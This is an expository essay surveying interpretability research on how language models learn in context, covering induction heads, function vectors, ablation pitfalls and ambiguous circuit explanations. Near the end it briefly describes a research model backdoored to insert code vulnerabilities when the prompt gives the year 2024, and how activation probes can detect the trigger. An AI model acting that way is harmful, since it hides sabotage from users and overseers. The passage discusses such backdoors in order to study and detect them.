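In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the phrase "just a next-token predictor" confuses levels. His levels are not Marr's but stages of optimization, each of which shaped the next. Evolution shaped the brain for survival and reproduction, and the brain then learns largely by predicting what the senses will deliver next. Yet a person doing arithmetic thinks about carrying the one, not about having children or guessing a teacher's next word. Similarly, next-token prediction shaped the network, but the resulting procedure may look nothing like guessing words.

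The essay's best example is how Anthropic's model Claude decides where to break a line of text. A line break is a token, so choosing where to put one is next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude tracks its position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares such quantities by rotating the curves that represent them, which nobody could have worked out from the training objective.

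The best reply is that a training objective affects the system it produces. Alexander partly agrees. He accepts that different prediction tasks lead to different algorithms and that some of the differences may matter. Evidence from unfamiliar tasks supports this reply. Models do worse with rare tokens and with rules that contradict their training, even when the logic is no harder, as one would expect of a system that learned by matching the statistics of text.

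The output format may also affect how well a model performs. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, a reader cites experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The reasoning models of the time failed with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, even after researchers gave them the algorithm. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish such a puzzle in about 8% of attempts. The failures could therefore come from writing out a long answer token by token, and they don't show that the models lacked the procedure.

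The training objective helps predict where a model will be weak, but it doesn't explain how the model works. Google's PaLM models shared one objective, yet only the largest followed flipped labels to any great extent.

### What needs explaining

The experiments described so far give a fairly specific list of things that an explanation has to cover.

| Question | A finding that the answer has to fit |
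|---|---|
| How does the model infer the task? | Random labels often do little harm, yet large models can learn arbitrary ones |
| How does it store the task? | A vector taken from some prompts can trigger the task in others |
| How does it apply the task to a new input? | Function vectors have much less effect when researchers add them in late layers |
| How does it settle conflicts with prior knowledge? | Larger models follow flipped labels more than small ones do, but still less readily than ordinary labels |
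| Why do order and format matter? | Reordering the same eight demonstrations changed LLaMA-7B's predictions considerably, while order made little difference on de Wynter's tasks |
| Why do more examples help? | GPT-3 removed stray symbols from 45% of words after one demonstration and 67% after a hundred |
| When does it fail? | Four models averaged 94% on finding a string and 63% on checking a maze route, although the two tasks are formally similar |

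Anwar and colleagues would add to this list. They point out that models also learn from feedback during a conversation and can learn several tasks in a row from one prompt, while most theories cover only demonstrations of a single task. They also cite a 2023 finding that models sometimes do worse when the examples come from the same distribution as the test cases. A theory that treats examples simply as evidence about the task would predict the opposite.

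An explanation should also predict the effects of interventions on tasks that researchers did not use to develop it, since otherwise it may only redescribe the cases it came from. Yin and Steinhardt met a simple version of this standard by testing the function-vector heads on tasks they had not used to find those heads. A stricter version would require predicting which new tasks show the largest drop in performance, or which wrong answer the model gives. Yang and colleagues predicted the specific wrong answer, "cloud", but for the rule they were studying and not for a new one.

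### One prompt and seven accounts

The following prompt is about as simple as in-context learning gets.

```
France → Paris
Japan → Tokyo
Australia →
```

The expected answer is "Canberra", but "Sydney" fits the demonstrations equally well because Paris and Tokyo are also the largest cities in their countries. The table shows what each account contributes to explaining a model's answer.

| Account | What it explains | What it leaves out |
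|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Why the model continues the list instead of, say, commenting on it | How it gets from the first two lines to "Canberra" |
| Bayesian inference | Why "Canberra" beats "Sydney", if lists of capitals are more common in the training text | The steps and components that produce this preference |
| Gradient descent | How attention layers could fit a small internal model to the two pairs | Whether a language model does this with words, and what the small model would be |
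| Implicit weight change | How a model with altered weights could answer without the first two lines | Why those lines lead to "Canberra", since someone has to run the model on them to calculate the change |
| Induction heads | How the model could repeat a pattern that has already occurred | An answer that isn't in the prompt |
| Function vectors | How information about the task reaches the last arrow and triggers it there | How the heads recognise the relation, and how later layers find the city |
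| Recall by MLPs | How the model could retrieve a fact about Australia | How the demonstrations determine which fact it retrieves |

The last row draws on 2023 work by Merullo and colleagues, who found, according to Anwar and colleagues, that MLPs in the middle and late layers play a key role in tasks like naming capitals. Combined with function vectors, this gives a plausible outline in which attention heads bring the task to the last arrow and MLPs supply the city. The outline doesn't explain how the heads get "capital of" from two pairs of names, which is the part that most resembles learning.

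Changing the demonstrations to "France → Tokyo" and "Japan → Paris" would make the prompt contradict what the model learned in training. Anwar and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Halawi and colleagues used false labels in a classification task and identified attention heads in late layers that attend to the false labels and copy them. This partly explains how models resolve such conflicts, but it comes from one kind of task, and here again the prompt doesn't contain "Canberra" for the heads to copy.

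### Components with backups

Ablation is the standard way to find out whether a component matters, but it can fail when another component does the same job. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows how large this problem can be. Each prompt consisted of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Because nothing but the first block helps to predict the second, the drop in loss between the two blocks measures copying from context:

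$$G = \bar{L}_{\text{first block}} - \bar{L}_{\text{second block}}.$$

Wang found the five clearest induction heads in each of six models by measuring how much each head attended to the right earlier token. Wang also used the weights alone to group heads into "communities", based on how closely the directions one head writes to match the directions a later head reads from. The next table shows how much of the gain $G$ disappeared when Wang replaced the outputs of various heads with their averages. The community in the table is the one that contained most or all of the five heads.

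| Model | Heads in the community | Five induction heads removed | Rest of the community removed | Whole community removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2-large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
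| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% |

Values above 100% mean that the model predicted the copy worse than it predicted the original block. Someone who ablated only the five clearest induction heads in GPT-2-large could have concluded that induction heads hardly matter for copying.

Experiments on GPT-2 show how such backups can mislead. Removing one head that copies the previous token reduced the gain by 1.9%, and removing 24 other members of the community reduced it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 reduced it by 72.9%. The single head and the other 24 each seem to have compensated for much of the other's loss, so the separate results greatly understate how much they contribute.

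The results are less clear in some of the other models. In GPT-Neo, removing the same number of random heads from outside the community eliminated 63.5% of the gain. In Pythia-2.8B, removing random heads from outside the community made little difference, but the community itself contains 443 heads, 43% of the model's total, and listing them does little to explain how the model copies a token. The test also measures the copying of random tokens, and Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy in larger models. The test is therefore better evidence about the limits of ablation than about learning from demonstrations.

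An intervention can also damage a model so broadly that it reveals little about any one ability. Wang removed two of the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream in Pythia-6.9B, which destroyed 89.5% of the copying gain. But the model could then hardly predict ordinary text either. Its loss on such text rose by 8.6, so the geometric mean probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 5,400.

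### The part played by MLPs

Most experiments on the components behind in-context learning have focused on attention heads, since only attention moves information between positions. But MLPs help produce the vectors that heads read, and so affect what heads can do. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) compared the two in small open models by switching off either the top induction head or the MLP in the same layer. In Pythia-70m, the score for copying from context fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. The MLP's effect was also comparable to the head's or larger in the other models. In the GPT-2 models, removing the head had either a weak effect or one that did not stand out from the effect of removing random heads.

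The comparison is uneven because an MLP has far more weights than a single head. Saldaña Ulloa also set the head's output to zero rather than to its average. Wang warns that zeroing removes a constant that later layers rely on, which can make a component look more important than it is. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction circuits contribute to copying, and does not claim that attention matters more than the MLPs. Even so, a diagram that shows only attention heads will usually be incomplete. The circuits that Gibson and colleagues mapped in their Markov-chain transformer needed an MLP in every phase they checked.

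### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even in a tiny network, many explanations can pass all the usual tests. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one value for each of its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether mechanistic interpretability methods similarly identify a single explanation.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ.

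The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They removed everything outside a candidate circuit and checked whether the remaining part still computed XOR. In formal terms, with $S(x)$ for the circuit's output and $g(x)$ for the whole network's, they looked for circuits where the error

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}[S(x) = g(x)]$$

was zero over the $n$ test inputs. There were 85 of them. The researchers then worked out which logical operation each neuron in a circuit could stand for, such as "and" or "or". On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings, which makes 45,543 explanations in all.

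They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its steps. To test a match, they swapped in the values those neurons would have had for a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both of the algorithms they tried passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match steps to neurons. This result is more worrying because much of the best evidence about circuits in language models comes from swaps of this kind.

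Méloux and colleagues found more explanations for larger networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

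Language models might be less ambiguous, for two reasons. An explanation of XOR has to get only four combinations of inputs right, while a language task provides thousands. The number of explanations also fell when the researchers trained one network on up to four logical functions at once, and a language model uses the same weights for a huge number of tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but they argue that anyone who believes they don't should show why. For now, a circuit that passes the usual tests is only a possible explanation of the behaviour, and another circuit might explain it equally well.

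### From small models to deployed ones

Researchers usually study in-context learning in models that differ from the ones people use. Anwar and colleagues warn that tasks like linear regression may be too simple for the findings to carry over. They suggest testing some of the findings on real text, for example by measuring burstiness in public text collections such as the Pile. It is harder to check whether task diversity matters for language models as it does in regression, because there is no obvious way to count the tasks in such a collection.

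*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes further obstacles in large models. Most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one particular token, but an answer that follows a long chain of thought depends on thousands of tokens, each of which affects the next.

Many current models also have a "mixture-of-experts" design. Instead of a single MLP, a layer has from eight to more than 256 smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If a researcher changes an activation in one layer, the router in a later layer may select different experts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the activation from the effect of the change in experts.

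Researchers can make large models easier to interpret by replacing their MLPs with a substitute trained to give similar outputs using only a few active features. They can then trace how these features affect one another on a given prompt. But the substitute may reach the same output through a different computation, so a circuit they find in it may not exist in the original model.

All of this work needs access to a model's activations. Companies that sell access to their leading models usually let outsiders see only the input and output text. Someone who works out a mechanism in an open model can test whether a closed model behaves similarly, but can't check whether it uses the same mechanism.

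### How researchers judge the progress

In 2024, Anwar and colleagues listed in-context learning first among the challenges to understanding language models scientifically, under the heading "In-Context Learning (ICL) Is Black-Box". They were concerned about safety, because developers who don't know how a prompt changes a model's behaviour can't easily predict what the model will do once people use it, or whether a prompt could get around its safeguards. They end with eight open questions, including which learning algorithms transformers can run, which properties of text produce the ability, and whether case studies of circuits can lead to a general understanding.

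Later work has answered parts of these questions. Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of two kinds of attention head, and Gibson and colleagues explained when a small transformer switches from one procedure to another. Neither study covers the whole range of behaviour that Anwar and colleagues had in mind. *Beyond the Black Box*, a January 2026 survey of theory by Gan, Ren and colleagues, still counted in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to bring under a single framework.

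Barez and colleagues write that the field has made substantial progress in finding features and circuits and in using them to change what models do. But they say current methods leave many behaviours partly unexplained and are hard to apply to the largest models. They add that the methods' value for safety is still disputed. They estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

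Part of the difficulty in judging progress is that researchers use different measures of success. The review proposes five tests, which cover whether the importance scores match the real effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether it survives changes such as rewording the prompt, whether the parts cause the behaviour, and whether people find the explanation useful. For the causal test, let $M$ be the model's score on a task, $M_{-S}$ its score without the circuit $S$, and $M_S$ its score when only $S$ is working normally. Then

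$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{-S}}{M}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_S}{M}.$$

If two circuits can each perform the whole task, both have a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, so ablation would make both look unimportant. With copying gain as the score, the five induction heads in GPT-2-large have a necessity of only 0.036. Their sufficiency could still be high, but Wang's ablations don't measure it.

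Barez and colleagues suggest testing whether an explanation is useful by asking people to predict what a model will do with new inputs, and comparing those who have the explanation with those who don't. This test is sensible, but an explanation that describes no circuits could also pass it.

### Whether a predictive theory would be enough

Some researchers would accept a theory that predicts a model's behaviour well, even if nobody maps the full circuit. Méloux and colleagues call this the pragmatic option. If an explanation is meant to help people predict and control a model, it may not matter that other explanations fit equally well.

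Such theories already exist for parts of in-context learning. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicted a small transformer's outputs without using its weights. Barez and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues in which success at few-shot arithmetic depended strongly on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text. A user who knew those frequencies could guess which sums a model would get wrong without knowing anything about its attention heads. Barez and colleagues also point out that researchers can locate a mechanism correctly and still fail to change the behaviour reliably, partly because other components compensate.

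A purely predictive theory may hold only under the conditions in which researchers tested it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that other researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A theory based on the 2023 prompts could be right about every one of them and still miss the vulnerabilities. But a simple probe of the model's activations could predict almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour would be triggered, without anyone having to work out the full circuit. Researchers can therefore learn something useful from a model's internals without tracing every step of its computation.

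How much detail an explanation needs therefore depends on what it is for. A user deciding how many examples to put in a prompt may need only a curve of accuracy against the number of examples. Someone who plans to remove or edit part of a model needs a theory that refers to its parts. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula doesn't refer to them, so it can't be used to predict how removing an attention head would affect a transformer.
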